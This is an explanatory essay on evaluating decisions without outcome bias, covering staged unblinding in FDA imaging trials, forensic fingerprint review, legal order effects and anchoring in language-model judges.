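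The rules of evidence can make her position worse. Parchomovsky and Stein note that many state courts exclude expert testimony that falls outside the scientific consensus, so Jane might not be able to present the case for her method. They expect inventors to respond by making small improvements to accepted techniques, or by developing new ones and never bringing them to market.

They propose two reforms. Courts could end custom's special status and compare costs and benefits directly, or they could keep the custom rules but give innovations the same status as custom. They accept that custom makes cases easier to decide and shields defendants from jurors' biases, but they argue that these benefits are limited while the value of innovation is almost limitless. That comparison should count only the innovation that the custom rules actually prevent, not everything that innovation could be worth.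 Comparing costs and benefits directly also brings back the problem that custom was meant to solve, because jurors would have to estimate Jane's 2% while looking at one of the patients she injured.

Custom can also drift towards excessive caution. If nobody knows exactly how much care a court will demand, prudent people take a little more than is customary. When enough of them do so, the extra care becomes customary, and the next prudent person has to take even more.

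### Failing in company

Judging by results can also encourage convention when the evaluators judge the method as well. John Maynard Keynes, in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), wrote of professional investors that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". He thought committees and boards would attribute an unconventional investor's success to rashness and show him little mercy if he failed. A committee that judged purely by results would instead prefer any success to any failure.

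*Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), by the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, explains why even a rational judge might treat a shared failure leniently. In their model, good managers tend to see the same evidence, so when it misleads one of them it misleads them all, while bad managers see only noise. Two managers who make the same mistake may therefore both be good but unlucky, whereas a manager who fails alone is probably a bad one.

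An example with invented figures shows the size of the effect. Suppose half of all managers are good. Good managers all receive the same signal, which is right 80% of the time, while each bad manager's signal is an independent coin toss. Two managers choose one after the other, and their employers expect each to follow his own signal.

| First manager | Second manager | Chance that the second is good |
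|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 65% |
| Wrong | Right | 53% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 46% |
| Right | Wrong | 13% |

Suppose the second manager sees the first one's choice and has extra evidence, unknown to his employer, that the choice has a 70% chance of being wrong. If he chooses differently, his employer's estimate of the chance that he is good will average 41%. If he copies the first manager, it will average 52%. He would need to be about 88% sure that the first manager was wrong before choosing differently gave him the higher average.

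The employer in this example has looked only at results. Because one of the two choices must be right, comparing the two managers' results also shows whether they chose the same way. If the employer ignored the first manager's result, the second would do best by choosing whatever he thought more likely to succeed, but the employer would be discarding evidence about that manager's ability. The herding also depends on good managers making the same mistakes, because if their errors were independent, failing together would look no better than failing alone.

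In the law of trusts, judging by results led to caution. A trustee invests money on someone else's behalf. Rachlinski describes how English courts once protected trustees who bought investments from a short approved list, mostly government bonds. In 1830 a Massachusetts court replaced the list with a more flexible rule that trustees should invest as prudent people manage their own money.

American courts then applied the flexible rule after investments had lost money, and repeatedly found those investments speculative. One court penalised a trustee over two holdings that made up less than 4% of a large and varied portfolio. Another held a trustee liable for not foreseeing the 1929 stock market crash. Trustees learned to buy the few kinds of investment that courts never condemned, much as they had under the old list. Rachlinski estimates that these rulings kept modern portfolio theory, which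 assesses the risk of a whole portfolio rather than each holding, out of trust law for about three decades. He concedes that some of the judges may have suspected self-dealing or found the trustees' strategies bizarre.

A trustee who lost money on an approved investment was safe, so these courts did not judge purely by results either. In both the trustee cases and the malpractice rule, a failure brings more blame if the plan was unusual. Suppose a conventional plan fails with probability *c*, an unconventional one fails with probability *u*, and failure of the unconventional plan brings *b* times as much blame. Someone who wants only to avoid blame will choose the unconventional plan if *b* is less than *c* / *u*. With Jane's figures, *c* / *u* is 2.5, so doctors would adopt her method if an unusual failure brought twice the usual blame, but not if it brought three times as much.

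### Which way of judging is more conservative

Judging plans encourages more conventional choices than judging outcomes does when people know what the judge considers competent and can't document their reasons for doing something else. The effect is stronger when conditions change faster than accepted practice, because the judge keeps rewarding methods that no longer work. Judging plans can also encourage bolder choices, because a person with good evidence for an unusual plan is safer with a panel that will never learn of a failure, provided the panel can follow the evidence.

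When employees are judged on results, the plan they choose depends largely on which results carry consequences. Suppose a conventional plan has an average result of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and an unconventional plan has an average of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 3. If a firm dismisses anyone whose result falls below −2, the risk of dismissal is 2% with the conventional plan and 20% with the unconventional one. Most employees would choose the conventional plan, although the unconventional one is better on average. If the firm instead promotes anyone whose result exceeds 2, the chance of promotion is 2% with the conventional plan and 31% with the unconventional one. Ambitious employees would then choose the unconventional plan even if its average were somewhat worse.

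A doctor's choice of method also depends on how many results the hospital will judge. Over 1,000 patients, a hospital would expect about 20 injuries with Jane's method and 50 with the customary one, so doctors who knew the hospital would judge them on that count would have good reason to switch. A doctor who expects a hearing about one injured patient would have much less reason to switch, because a single injury can't show that the new method is safer.

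## How staged unblinding works

Staged unblinding reveals information to a reviewer in a fixed order and records a judgment at each step. A panel reviewing one injured patient's treatment can use it to consider the injury without letting it decide the case. In the simplest version, the reviewer reads what the doctor knew and writes a process verdict, a judgment of the decision made before seeing how it turned out. Someone else locks the verdict so nobody can alter it. The reviewer then learns the outcome and writes down what has changed and why.

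### Why the blind verdict has to come first

Raters must judge a decision blind before they learn its outcome, because they can't forget the outcome on request. The order wouldn't matter to a perfect reasoner. In the earlier statistical model, the best estimate of decision quality is 0.444*p* + 0.111*y*, where *p* is the blind rating and *y* the outcome, regardless of which arrives first.

Suppose a reviewer would rate a decision 1 without knowing the outcome, and the outcome is −4, which is very bad. The correct estimate is

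0.444 × 1 + 0.111 × (−4) = 0

so this was an average decision. Now suppose the reviewer already knows the outcome and allows for it by reporting *p* + 0.25*y*, which is also 0. A board that mistakes this for a blind rating will put it into the same formula and get

0.444 × 0 + 0.111 × (−4) = −0.444

The board has counted the outcome twice, and it now thinks an average decision was below average.

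The reviewer weighted the outcome correctly relative to the file, and the board's formula is correct for blind ratings. But combining the two steps raises the variance of the error from 0.444 to 0.506, slightly worse than the 0.5 the board would have achieved by never looking at the outcome.

If the board knew that the reviewer had added exactly 0.25*y*, it could leave out its own adjustment. But a reported 0 might also come from a reviewer who ignored the outcome and thought the plan was average, in which case −0.444 would be the right answer. The board can't distinguish these cases from the number alone, and the reviewer may not know which one applies either. A locked blind rating removes this ambiguity because the reviewer gives it before seeing the outcome.

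### Two locked readings of a scan

Drug regulators use staged unblinding to test medical imaging drugs, which patients take to make scans show more. A trial has to test whether doctors reach the right diagnosis from the scans, and a doctor who already knows the diagnosis can easily find signs of it in the image.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) described a three-step procedure, which it calls sequential unblinding, in *Developing Medical Imaging Drug and Biological Products Part 3* (June 2004). This guidance is non-binding, and companies may use another approach that satisfies the law. The FDA lists the companion volume, *Developing Medical Imaging Drug and Biological Products Part 2* (June 2004), as final. *Developing Drugs for Optical Imaging* (2025) came out as a draft marked "not for implementation" and covers only one class of imaging drugs.

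In the first step, readers see the images and almost nothing else. They don't know the true diagnosis, what happened to the patient, the patient's medical history or the results of other tests. As far as possible, they also don't know which drug produced the image. The trial's staff remove names and other identifiers, mix the images together and present them in random order. They also don't tell readers the rules for admitting patients to the trial, because those rules could reveal how common the disease is among the patients.

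Each reader's findings then go into a locked dataset. The FDA wants a locking method that others can validate, so that nobody can change a reading after learning more or hearing from the company, the trial's doctors or another reader.

In the second step, readers evaluate the images again with clinical information, such as the patient's history and laboratory results, but still without the diagnosis or outcome. The trial's plan specifies in advance which information they will get, and they get the same kinds of information for every patient. The staff lock these readings too.

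In the third step, researchers compare both sets of readings with the truth standard, an independent method of establishing the diagnosis, such as a biopsy. They must specify in the plan beforehand what each step will test and which set of readings will be the main evidence that the drug works.

The first lock preserves a record of how well readers do with the images alone. Suppose they classify 70% of patients correctly at that stage and 85% once they also have the clinical information. If the company had recorded only the second reading, it could have reported 85% without anyone knowing how much the images had contributed. A reader who learns that a patient smokes heavily and is coughing blood, for example, may suspect lung cancer before looking at the scan.

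Two readings still don't show how much the drug adds to what doctors would know without it. If doctors could classify 80% of patients correctly from the clinical information and an ordinary scan, the drug would add only five percentage points. Measuring that takes another reading, and the FDA allows trials to add stages.

Locking also keeps readers independent of one another. They may meet to agree on a joint reading only after the staff have locked their individual ones. The FDA doesn't accept joint readings as the main evidence, because readers who have talked to each other provide only one evaluation. It doesn't accept readings by people who know the diagnosis as the main evidence either, but these can show whether the blind results are consistent.

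### The Mayfield fingerprint

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Investigators found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators, and the FBI Laboratory matched it to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The FBI arrested him in May. About two weeks later, Spanish police identified an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud, as the source of the print, and the FBI released Mayfield and apologised.

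*A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, 2011) describes how the mistake developed. The first examiner marked seven points on the Madrid print, such as places where a ridge ended or split, and used them to search a database of known prints. After seeing Mayfield's print, he changed his interpretation of five of the seven. The resemblance between the prints then led him to see further similarities that weren't there.

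The inspectors called this circular reasoning. The examiner was supposed to test whether Mayfield's print matched the one from Madrid, but he used Mayfield's print to decide what the Madrid print looked like. The inspectors found no deliberate misconduct, and the laboratory's procedures had not required him to finish examining the Madrid print before looking at Mayfield's.

The FBI now uses what it calls a linear method. Examiners must complete and document their analysis of the crime-scene print before they look at any known print. If they later rely on anything that differs from that analysis, they must document it separately. A second examiner checks every identification. In the riskiest cases, such as those that depend on a single print, the second examiner doesn't know what the first concluded.

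These rules don't explicitly prohibit circular reasoning or tell examiners to give less weight to features they noticed only after seeing the suspect's print. Trainers do tell examiners to treat such changes to their analysis with caution. The inspectors would have preferred similar language in the procedures, which examiners are more likely to consult, but they accepted the reforms as sufficient.

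### What examiners change after the reveal

*Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2014) measured how often examiners revise their first analysis. Each of the 170 working examiners received 22 pairs of prints. The software showed only the crime-scene print until the examiner had marked its features and judged its quality. It then showed a known print and recorded every later change to the markings.

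Examiners had added or deleted points on the crime-scene print in 90.3% of the cases where they declared a match. Every examiner revised at least some markings. In the one false match the study recorded, the examiner had added almost all of the matching points after seeing the known print.

A rule that treated any revision as suspicious would therefore flag nine out of ten matches, nearly all of them correct. Very large revisions may be a better warning sign, but a single false match is too little evidence to set a threshold. The first record at least lets a supervisor see whether most of the evidence for a match appeared only after the examiner saw the suspect's print.

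Some revisions were also improvements. Examiners initially judged some prints good enough to rule a suspect out but not to identify one. In 26% of the cases where such a print came from the same finger as the known print, they later declared a match. A complete ban on revision would have prevented those correct identifications.

People may also change their minds without learning anything new. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which fingerprint experts who saw the same prints twice reached a different conclusion 10% of the time. To measure how much the reveal itself changes verdicts, an organisation should ask some reviewers to look again without learning the outcome, and compare how often they change their minds with how often reviewers who learn the outcome do.

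### Limits on revising an early judgment

Sequential unmasking, a 2008 proposal for DNA analysis, let examiners make unlimited changes after seeing the suspect's profile as long as they documented them. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, thought this was too permissive because documentation makes a biased change easier to spot but doesn't prevent it. They didn't want to forbid changes, though, because the suspect's sample can alert an examiner to a real oversight.

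Their alternative, Linear Sequential Unmasking, keeps the same order but restricts revisions. A laboratory could cap the number of changes, perhaps as a proportion of the original analysis. It could also let examiners add features but not delete any. The second rule would do little about an error like the false match in Ulery and colleagues' study, where the examiner's additions were the problem.

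In Dror and colleagues' most developed option, examiners record how sure they are of each part of the first analysis, for example by marking features green, yellow or red. An examiner can easily justify a later change to a feature marked as doubtful. Changing one marked as certain might require a blind review by a colleague, or the laboratory might forbid it. If the first analysis contains many doubtful features, several examiners can analyse the print independently and agree on a reading before any of them sees the suspect's print.

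The same approach would work for reviewing a business decision. A reviewer who wrote "I am not sure the sales forecast was realistic" can revise that point later. But if the reviewer wrote "the forecast was clearly sound" and then calls it reckless after a loss, they should have to explain what the loss revealed about the forecast.

### Deciding what to reveal when

Many forensic tasks don't involve comparing two samples, so they have no obvious first and second stage. In 2021 Dror and Jeff Kukucka extended the method to cover them, calling the new version Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded. It uses three criteria to decide what an examiner should see and in what order:

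- Biasing power is how strongly the information pushes an examiner towards a particular conclusion.
- Objectivity is how little its meaning varies from one examiner to another.
- Relevance is how essential it is to the task.

*Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that examiners should start with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. Quigley-McBride and colleagues designed a worksheet for applying these criteria. The user names the information and its source, rates the information from 1 to 5 on each criterion, and describes how to limit any harm it might do, according to *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025), a summary by CSAFE, the research centre that funded the work.

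Quigley-McBride and colleagues also published their own ratings, based on earlier experiments. They reversed two of the criteria so that a high number is always a reason for caution.

| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample from the crime scene | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Suspect's sample, for comparison | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Rankings from a fingerprint database search | 4 | 4 | 3 |
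| Another examiner's conclusion | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| The suspect's confession | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The suspect's sample can bias the examiner, but the examiner can't do the job without it, so they see it late in the process. A confession is irrelevant to whether two fingerprints match, so the examiner should never hear of it. Ideally, a case manager screens the material before it reaches the examiner, but this screening often fails. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, cites research in which fingerprint experts were exposed to information about the suspect's criminal history more than 40% of the time.

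When a reviewer judges a decision, the outcome is more like the suspect's sample than the confession. It can strongly bias the reviewer but can also be relevant, as in the surgeon's case, so the reviewer should see it late. In the roulette case it is irrelevant, and the reviewer doesn't need to see it at all.

Sealing the wrong information can do harm. George Floyd died in 2020 while a police officer knelt on his neck. The pathologist who examined him declined to watch the video of the arrest before the autopsy, saying that this would avoid bias. The body showed heart disease and fentanyl but no obvious airway injury. Freeman and Strömmer (2021), in *Letter to the Editor re: Dror and Kukucka*, argue that the circumstances of a death in custody are a pivotal starting point and that nobody should hide them at any stage. Dror and Kukucka had themselves used the case to show that unmasking information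 in sequence can impede an investigation.

*Evaluating the validity of testimony* recommends that a pathologist examine the body first. That order is safer when the examiner can look again, but an autopsy may destroy evidence the pathologist didn't know to look for. Reviewers of a decision rarely face this problem because they can reread the file. They should still see all the circumstances the decision maker knew, however upsetting, with only later events sealed.

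### Whether the order protects the final judgment

In *Bias is persistent*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2024) tested whether people judge better if they see biasing information late. They asked 308 lay participants with some instruction in the task to assess how likely a fictional offender was to commit another crime. Participants used a standard scoring tool, which specifies the relevant facts and how to combine them. Some also read irrelevant details about the case, either before or after using the tool.

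The irrelevant details biased the final assessments just as much when participants read them afterwards. Kukucka and Quigley-McBride objected that the expanded method would have excluded irrelevant details altogether. They also pointed out that participants learned the correct score after using the tool, which doesn't happen in real cases, and that the design couldn't show how participants' thinking had changed.

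In *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* (2025), Oberlader and Verschuere replied that psychologists who assess offenders often have little guidance on what is relevant, so they probably do use irrelevant details. Oberlader and Verschuere had supplied the correct score so that everyone would start from the same point. They agreed that later studies should use experts and test the whole method, including the documentation of changes.

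The experiment suggests that starting blind does not keep reviewers unbiased once they learn the outcome. Locking the first verdict still protects against this bias, because the blind judgment stays on file whatever the reviewer thinks later. An organisation loses that protection if it discards the first verdict and acts on the last one. How the first verdict affects the second is a separate problem.

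### Three uses for a revealed outcome

Once an organisation has a locked verdict and an outcome, it can use the outcome to score the judge, allow a documented revision, or calculate a combined score.

The FDA's procedure uses the true diagnosis only to score how accurate the readings were, and so to find out how useful the drug is. Nobody asks the readers to reconsider, and they don't need to learn the diagnosis.

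Scoring works well here because a truth standard contains little luck. A decision's outcome usually contains a lot, so finding out who judges well from outcomes is slow. In the statistical model, suppose a good reviewer's ratings have an error variance of 1 and a poor reviewer's have an error variance of 4. If their employer could check the ratings against true quality, each reviewer would have to rate about 50 decisions to distinguish the difference in their accuracy clearly from chance. With only outcomes to check against, and a luck variance of 4, each would have to rate about 500, which a hospital might collect but a company board won't.

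The FBI's linear method and Linear Sequential Unmasking both let examiners revise their earlier judgments after seeing the suspect's print. The FBI requires examiners to document changes, while Dror and colleagues would also restrict them. Neither method reveals the outcome of the case, and the true source of a print often remains unknown. Ulery and colleagues could also score their examiners because they knew which prints matched.

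Neither procedure calculates a combined score. The hybrid group in the forecasting tournament received a combined score, and the formula 0.444*p* + 0.111*y* also produces one. Registered Reports, by contrast, keep the result out of the decision to publish.

An organisation has to keep the verdict locked before the outcome was revealed separate from any later revision. Only the locked verdict should count towards a reviewer's accuracy, since a reviewer who knows the outcome can revise their verdict to match it. A combined score should also start from the locked verdict, because a revised one may already reflect the outcome, and adding the outcome again would repeat the board's mistake.

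### A protocol for one decision

Suppose a furniture maker signs a two-year contract to buy all its timber from one supplier. The purchasing manager expects the company to save £1.2 million if the supplier stays in business and to lose £6 million if it fails. She puts the chance of failure at 5%, so by her estimates the contract is worth £840,000 on average. The supplier goes bankrupt eleven months later.

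The company should have decided in advance to review this contract, for example through a policy of reviewing every contract above a certain size after a year. If it reviews only failures, reviewers can infer from the request that the contract failed.

The company secretary, who takes no part in the rating, holds the sealed material, which includes the outcome and everything written after the contract was signed. She also checks the older documents for clues to the outcome, such as a folder that someone has renamed "insolvency". Two reviewers from outside the purchasing department work separately.

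| Stage | What the reviewers see | What goes on record |
|---|---|---|
| At signing | Nothing yet | The manager's options, odds and reasons, including impressions that aren't in the file |
| 1. Situation | The options and the information available, but not the choice | What each reviewer would have done, and the chance they give the supplier of failing |
| 2. Decision | The manager's choice and her statement | A rating, their confidence in each main point, and any missing fact that would change the rating |
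| 3. Outcome | The bankruptcy and its cost | Each change of mind and the reason for it, next to the original verdict |
| 4. Enquiry | Any new facts about what the manager could have known | A rating by a new reviewer who doesn't know the outcome |

The manager's statement at signing is worth the effort because it records knowledge that would otherwise never reach the file. If she writes it after the bankruptcy, she may misremember the odds she estimated or use the statement to defend herself. The reviewers choose for themselves before they see what she did, so her choice doesn't shape their reading of the options. The secretary locks both verdicts at the end of stage 2, before the reviewers talk to each other or learn the outcome.

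At stage 3, a reviewer may not lower a rating just because the supplier failed, since the manager had already allowed for a 5% chance of failure. The reviewer may cite something they misread, or a question the bankruptcy raises about what the manager could have found out. If the change contradicts a point the reviewer had marked as certain, the secretary sends that point to another reviewer who doesn't know the outcome.

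Here, both reviewers ask whether the supplier was already in trouble when the manager signed. The secretary finds that the supplier's public accounts, filed two months before the signing, showed missed loan payments. She gives a new reviewer the original file and these accounts, along with the rival suppliers' accounts so that the new material doesn't hint at what happened. If this reviewer thinks a competent manager would have checked the accounts, the company should lower its verdict on the decision. The bankruptcy prompted the search for the accounts, but the new reviewer rates the decision without knowing about it.

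If the accounts had looked healthy, the original verdict would stand. Suppose the two reviewers' locked ratings average 1, on a scale where 0 is a typical decision. If the company also wants a combined score, two independent ratings deserve more weight than one, so with the model's figures the score is 0.615 times the average rating plus 0.077 times the outcome. If the bankruptcy counts as −4, the combined score is 0.31, which is still above average. The company should choose the weights and the outcome scale before anyone knows what happened.

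What the company does next depends on both the process and the result.

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Good process | Credit the decision, and don't assume that the odds were right | Don't penalise the manager; look for missing facts and reconsider the odds for future contracts |
| Bad process | Correct the process as if the contract had failed; ask whether the manager had an unrecorded reason | Correct the process; deal with the financial loss separately |

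The manager most needs protection when a good process leads to a bad result. The company may still learn from the result, perhaps that suppliers fail more than 5% of the time, and can use a higher estimate next time without blaming her.

A bad process should be corrected even when it produces a good result, though the company will be tempted to do nothing. If the manager had ignored the missed loan payments and the supplier had survived, she would have taken the same unjustified risk and should get the same correction. But she may have known something the reviewers didn't, such as a bank's agreement to rescue the supplier. She should have the chance to show this, preferably with a document from the time.

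When a decision and its outcome are both bad, the flaw in the decision may not have caused the loss, though it is easy to assume it did. For example, a manager might skip the credit check on a supplier whose mill then burns down. She should have made the check, but it wouldn't have prevented the fire, and a new rule about credit checks won't prevent future fires.

The company should also make the stage 4 enquiry for a random sample of successful contracts. Suppose managers missed an available warning in 20 of 100 contracts, and four of those 20 failed. If the company searches for missed warnings only after failures, it will correct four managers and never discover that 16 others made the same mistake.

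## How a locked first verdict affects the second

Locking a blind verdict prevents anyone from changing it, but the verdict can still influence what the reviewer thinks next. The furniture maker's reviewers have already committed to a number when they learn that the timber supplier went bankrupt, and that commitment can distort their second verdict in three ways.

Suppose a reviewer's blind estimate of the decision is 0.5, and the correct estimate after the bankruptcy is 0. The reviewer might lower the estimate only to 0.2 because of anchoring, the tendency to start from a number one has seen and adjust too little. Even a meaningless number can have this effect. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop and then estimated what percentage of UN countries are African. People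 typically answered 25% if the wheel stopped at 10, and 45% if it stopped at 65.

The reviewer might also stop at 0.2 because she doesn't want to contradict herself. Anchoring and reluctance lead to the same number, but showing her 0.5 to a new reviewer could help tell them apart. If the new reviewer also stops at 0.2, anchoring is probably the cause, whereas reluctance is more likely if only the original reviewer does.

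Exaggeration works in the opposite direction. Because she has just called the contract sound, the reviewer may react more strongly to the bankruptcy and end at −0.2.

In the earlier statistical model, a reviewer who always adjusted too much or too little by this proportion would still gain 84% of the accuracy that the outcome can add. A modest distortion therefore leaves the second verdict useful, but a company can't correct for it without knowing which way its reviewers err.

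### Holding to a first opinion

*Evaluating the validity of testimony* cites a 1969 study of students acting as jurors. Those who tentatively chose innocent tended to acquit at the end, and those who tentatively chose guilty were more likely to convict. This doesn't show that stating a verdict had any effect, because a student who found the early evidence weak would probably still have doubts later. Testing for an effect requires a comparison group that hears the same evidence without giving a tentative verdict.

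*Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making* (Wojciechowski, White and colleagues, 2025) reviews more direct evidence. Carlson and Russo (2001) found that people who had formed a tentative verdict interpreted identical evidence as more consistent with it. Yearsley and Pothos (2016) varied how often people judged a suspect's guilt as evidence came in, and found that those who gave more judgments were less likely to abandon their initial belief.

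One explanation is that revising a conclusion takes more effort than interpreting new information to fit it. Linne, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential information processing in persuasion*, give the example of a restaurant with a short menu. A short menu is normally a drawback, but people who had already read that the restaurant used only fresh ingredients saw it more favourably because they associated short menus with fresh food.

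Linne and colleagues also expect the opposite reaction when new information clashes too strongly with the first impression. A reviewer who has praised the timber contract might dismiss a late delivery as bad luck but overreact to a bankruptcy. Their theory is about persuasion rather than formal verdicts, and they haven't yet specified how large a clash makes people switch reactions.

### From adverts to criminal cases

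White, Pothos and Busemeyer (2014), in *Sometimes it does hurt to ask*, tested whether merely expressing an impression changes the next one. Participants saw two invented adverts, one pleasant and one unpleasant. Sometimes they rated both on a nine-point scale, and sometimes only the second. The order of the adverts was the same in both procedures, so it could not explain any difference between them.

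In three experiments by White and colleagues, rating the first advert made ratings of the second more extreme. An unpleasant advert seemed worse to people who had just rated a pleasant one than to people who had only looked at the pleasant one, and a pleasant advert seemed better after people had rated an unpleasant one. This is the opposite of simple anchoring, which would have pulled the second rating towards the first.

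They had predicted the pattern from quantum probability, a set of mathematical rules psychologists have borrowed from physics, in which measuring something changes its state. The pattern matters for staged reviews whether or not that explanation is right. But rating two adverts is not much like revising a verdict on one decision.

Wojciechowski and colleagues' experiment is closer. They used simplified versions of six real Polish criminal cases, each with a passage suggesting guilt and a passage suggesting innocence. The 120 participants included judges, prosecutors, defence attorneys and people without legal training. They rated the defendant's guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty), either once at the end or after each passage.

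In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave English translations of the same cases to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. Each model judged 720 cases in separate sessions, so nothing carried over from one case to the next. The table shows the average final guilt rating.

| | Innocence passage last, one rating | Innocence passage last, two ratings | Guilt passage last, one rating | Guilt passage last, two ratings |
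|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.54 | 4.00 | 5.38 | 5.77 |
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 4.24 | 4.77 | 6.04 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 | 4.75 | 5.02 | 5.35 |

Giving an early rating shifted people's final rating by about half a point towards whichever passage came last. Reversing the order of the passages changed the final rating by 0.84 points when people gave only that rating, and by 1.77 points when they also gave an early one. Wojciechowski and colleagues found no evidence that legal professionals were less susceptible, but with 120 people in four groups, they could have missed a modest difference.

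If the same thing happens in a staged review, a reviewer who records a blind verdict will give the outcome more weight afterwards than one who reads the file without rating it. The effect is probably small, because the shifts were less than a fifth of the typical spread of the ratings. When Aiyer and colleagues repeated the bypass case, the patient's death or survival shifted ratings of the physician by 1.10 times the typical spread. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but asking for a blind verdict seems to do much less harm than omitting it.

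GPT-4o behaved differently from people. An early rating raised its final rating of guilt in both orders, by 0.70 and 1.27 points. Bessis and colleagues suggest that the model may anchor on its own earlier answer, which remains in the conversation. But simple anchoring fits only one of the two orders. When the model had read only the passage suggesting innocence, its early rating should have been low, which would have pulled the final rating down. Alternatively, any extra question may change the answer. Researchers could test this by replacing the first rating with a question unrelated to guilt.

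GPT-5.2 was less affected by an early rating, which made almost no difference when the innocence passage came last and added 0.33 points when the guilt passage came last. Both models are now old, and newer ones may be affected even less.

Bessis and colleagues also tried three instructions: to act as a legal expert, to reason carefully, and to be ready to justify the rating. None of them reliably reduced the effect of an early rating in either model. The first and third increased the effect in GPT-5.2.

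These experiments show that the procedure changed the answer, but not which procedure gave the better answer, because nobody knew the correct probability of guilt in each case.

### Model judges that see an earlier score

Companies increasingly use language models to grade work, including work by other models. When a model revises an answer that failed, the next judge's instructions may include the earlier score. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested whether including it changes the new score.

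The researchers used 20 tasks, divided equally among summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual questions. Each task had one fixed answer of moderate to good quality, which eight models scored from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. Some prompts contained only the task, the answer and the marking criteria. Others added that the answer was a revision, and still others also included an attempt number and a previous score. The researchers picked that score at random from below the pass mark, so it carried no information about the answer. They made 192,000 requests and obtained 185,271 usable scores.

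Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw the earlier score. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear change. Small drops can matter near a pass mark. The share of answers that passed fell by 22 percentage points with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and by 14 with GPT-4.1.

Some adjustment would have been reasonable, because a real failing grade from another judge is evidence that an answer has faults, and the models had no information showing that the earlier scores were random. But a judge that used the grade as evidence should have lowered its score more after an earlier 1.0 than after an earlier 3.9. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1's score fell from 5.00 to about 4.36 in both cases. On a summary, however, its score fell by about 0.27 for each one-point drop in the earlier score.

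The prompts with an earlier score also contained an attempt number, so the score may not have caused the whole drop. And because every earlier score was a failing one, the experiment didn't test whether a high score would have made the judges too generous.

A second test used 441 marketing messages that people had sorted into three categories by whether the messages broke the rules. An older model had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it judged the messages afresh, but only 11.3% when it saw the older model's label. The researchers then attached wrong labels to the other 219 messages, and GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%.

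They also tried two instructions on GPT-4.1, one to analyse each criterion separately before scoring and the other to disregard earlier scores and attempt numbers.

| Instruction | Change in the score of one summary after seeing an earlier score | Change in accuracy on 219 messages after seeing a wrong label | Extra text processed for the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.43 points | −7.8 percentage points | none |
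| Analyse each criterion first | −0.63 points | −5.5 percentage points | 17.7% |
| Disregard earlier scores | −0.46 points | 0.0 percentage points | 6.2% |

The warning protected accuracy on the 219 messages but did not help the summary. It also did not fully protect GPT-4.1 on the messages that the older model had mislabelled. With the warning, GPT-4.1 corrected 29.7% of those errors when it saw no label and 22.5% when it saw the wrong one. Kapetanovic and colleagues conclude that the direct safeguard is to leave irrelevant earlier scores out of the prompt.

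### Objections from forensic practice

Forensic specialists have raised other objections to sequential unmasking. Freeman and Strömmer objected to hiding the circumstances of George Floyd's death from the pathologist, and they also proposed a check that doesn't depend on the order in which the examiner receives information. The examiner asks how likely Floyd would have been to die suddenly of heart disease and fentanyl if nobody had restrained him. They argue that the less likely that is, the more likely it is that the restraint killed him.

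That reasoning also requires an estimate of how dangerous the restraint was. Suppose, with invented figures, that the heart disease and the drug had a one-in-a-million chance of killing him in those nine minutes, and that the restraint had a one-in-a-hundred chance. The restraint would then be 10,000 times more likely to be the cause. If the restraint's chance had also been one in a million, the two explanations would be equally likely, and the low figure for the disease and the drug would not show that the restraint killed him.

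Freeman and Strömmer also propose that the examiner imagine different people while keeping the other facts the same. In their example, a large Black man kneels on the neck of a slight, handcuffed white woman who has a prescription for the fentanyl in her blood. An examiner who would call her death a homicide, but hesitates to call Floyd's death one, has let irrelevant details affect the judgment.

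A company could use the same check by asking whether its reviewers would criticise the timber contract if a respected director had signed it. The check is less useful against outcome bias, because people who know that the supplier failed find it hard to imagine what they would have thought without that knowledge. Freeman and Strömmer offered their approach to supplement sequential unmasking, not replace it.

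Specialists also disagree about the right order for reviewing evidence. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* surveyed 52 legal psychologists about an invented case of child abuse. Nineteen would read the transcript of the child's interview, then watch the recording, then read the suspect's statement. Sixteen would watch the recording before reading the transcript. Those who began with the recording considered it the most accurate evidence, while some of the others worried that the child's visible emotions would bias them.

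The survey favours starting with the recording. It also advises experts to note, after each new piece of evidence, whether their preliminary conclusion has changed. Yearsley and Pothos's experiment suggests that making a judgment at every step could make experts less willing to change their minds.

In some work, examiners can't simply exclude the information that might bias them. Oberlader and Verschuere point out that German law requires an individual assessment of an offender's risk, beyond what a standard scoring tool provides. Someone therefore has to decide which details are relevant in each case.

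### Whether staging makes final verdicts more accurate

There is very little direct evidence that a locked first verdict affects the second. *Bias is persistent*, the experiment on assessing an offender's risk, is by its own account the first to test sequencing in that field. A standard scoring tool rated a fictional offender's risk as below average, and participants then decided whether to depart from that rating. Among those who saw no irrelevant details, 48% departed from it, nearly always to raise it. The figure was 76% among those who read irrelevant details before using the tool and 72% among those who read them afterwards.

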